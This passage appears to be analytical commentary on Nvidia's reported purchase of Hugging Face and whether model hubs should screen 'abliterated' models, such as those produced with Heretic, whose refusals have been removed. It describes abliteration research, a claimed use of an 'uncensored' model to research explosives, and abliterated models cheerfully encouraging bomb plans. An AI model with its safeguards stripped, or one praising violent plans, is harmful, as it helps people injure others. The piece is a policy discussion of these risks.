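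The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and CNBC separately confirmed that an inquiry exists, as EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes.

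Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. These promises concern competition and give little indication of which models the hub will remove for safety, though the announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve.

Nvidia has posted more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so screening would put it in the awkward position of setting the test for both its own models and its competitors'. It could favour some models without obvious dishonesty by choosing questions or a threshold that suited them.

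Nvidia may be more likely to screen too little than too much, because it earns money when people run models, whether or not those models refuse. In July, Huang published an open letter arguing that open weights widen access to AI and make effective safeguards easier to develop, because more people can examine the models. Wright reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Those two companies sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones. These interests are a reason to discount both sides' claims a little, but they don't make either side wrong.

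The best answer to the worry about concentrated power is that Hugging Face already has this power. It decides what appears on its trending list, and it removed Audnai's model without saying which rule the model broke. A published test would at least let outsiders check whether the company had treated similar models, including Nvidia's, alike. If Hugging Face didn't screen models, it would keep the same discretion, and outsiders would see less of how it was used.

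Competition between hubs also offers some protection, provided each hub makes its own decisions. Hubs could usefully share test questions and results while setting different limits. If they all adopted a single list of banned models, one hub's mistake would prevent the author from publishing the model on any of them.

### Weidmann, Arditi and the case for stricter hosting

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Michigan Public that a "very small set of entities" already decides what AI may say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that the powerful will keep unrestricted models for themselves and so make their position permanent. He is working to keep Heretic available in case hubs take abliterated models down.

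The argument about power has some merit. AI companies run versions of their own models with fewer refusals, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the July break-in. But giving everyone the same freedom also gives it to people who want to hurt others. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. That is only a claim, and the article does not say whether the answers were any good.

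Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, and told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards just "turns a model into an answering machine". Hunter told Michigan Public that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on somebody with no other social contact. His experience suggests that Weidmann's comparison is incomplete, because a search engine doesn't praise the person using it. A test that counts only refusals would not measure this encouragement, so a hub that shared Hunter's concern would also need to grade the tone of the answers.

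Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, is less sure than Weidmann. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), he and his colleagues explained why they published the method even though it could remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. People could already do the same by fine-tuning, so the researchers concluded that their work lowered the barrier only marginally and did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models. They also warned that the risk, which they considered relatively low at the time, could become significant in the near future as models improved.

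That warning looks well founded after GLM-5.3's results in Anthropic's exploit tests. The researchers' reasoning about marginal harm may still be right, because abliteration is even easier than it was in 2024. But a small added risk matters more when the existing risk is serious.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is far from distributing the results on a mass scale, and called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". The evidence that developers mostly use whichever models are easiest to install supports his view. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against the attacks he worries about.

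Woodward suggests talking to Hugging Face but does not propose a specific rule. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, is more specific. According to Michigan Public, it says hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once the weights are public. Much of what people make with Heretic would probably not count as trained specifically for harmful purposes.
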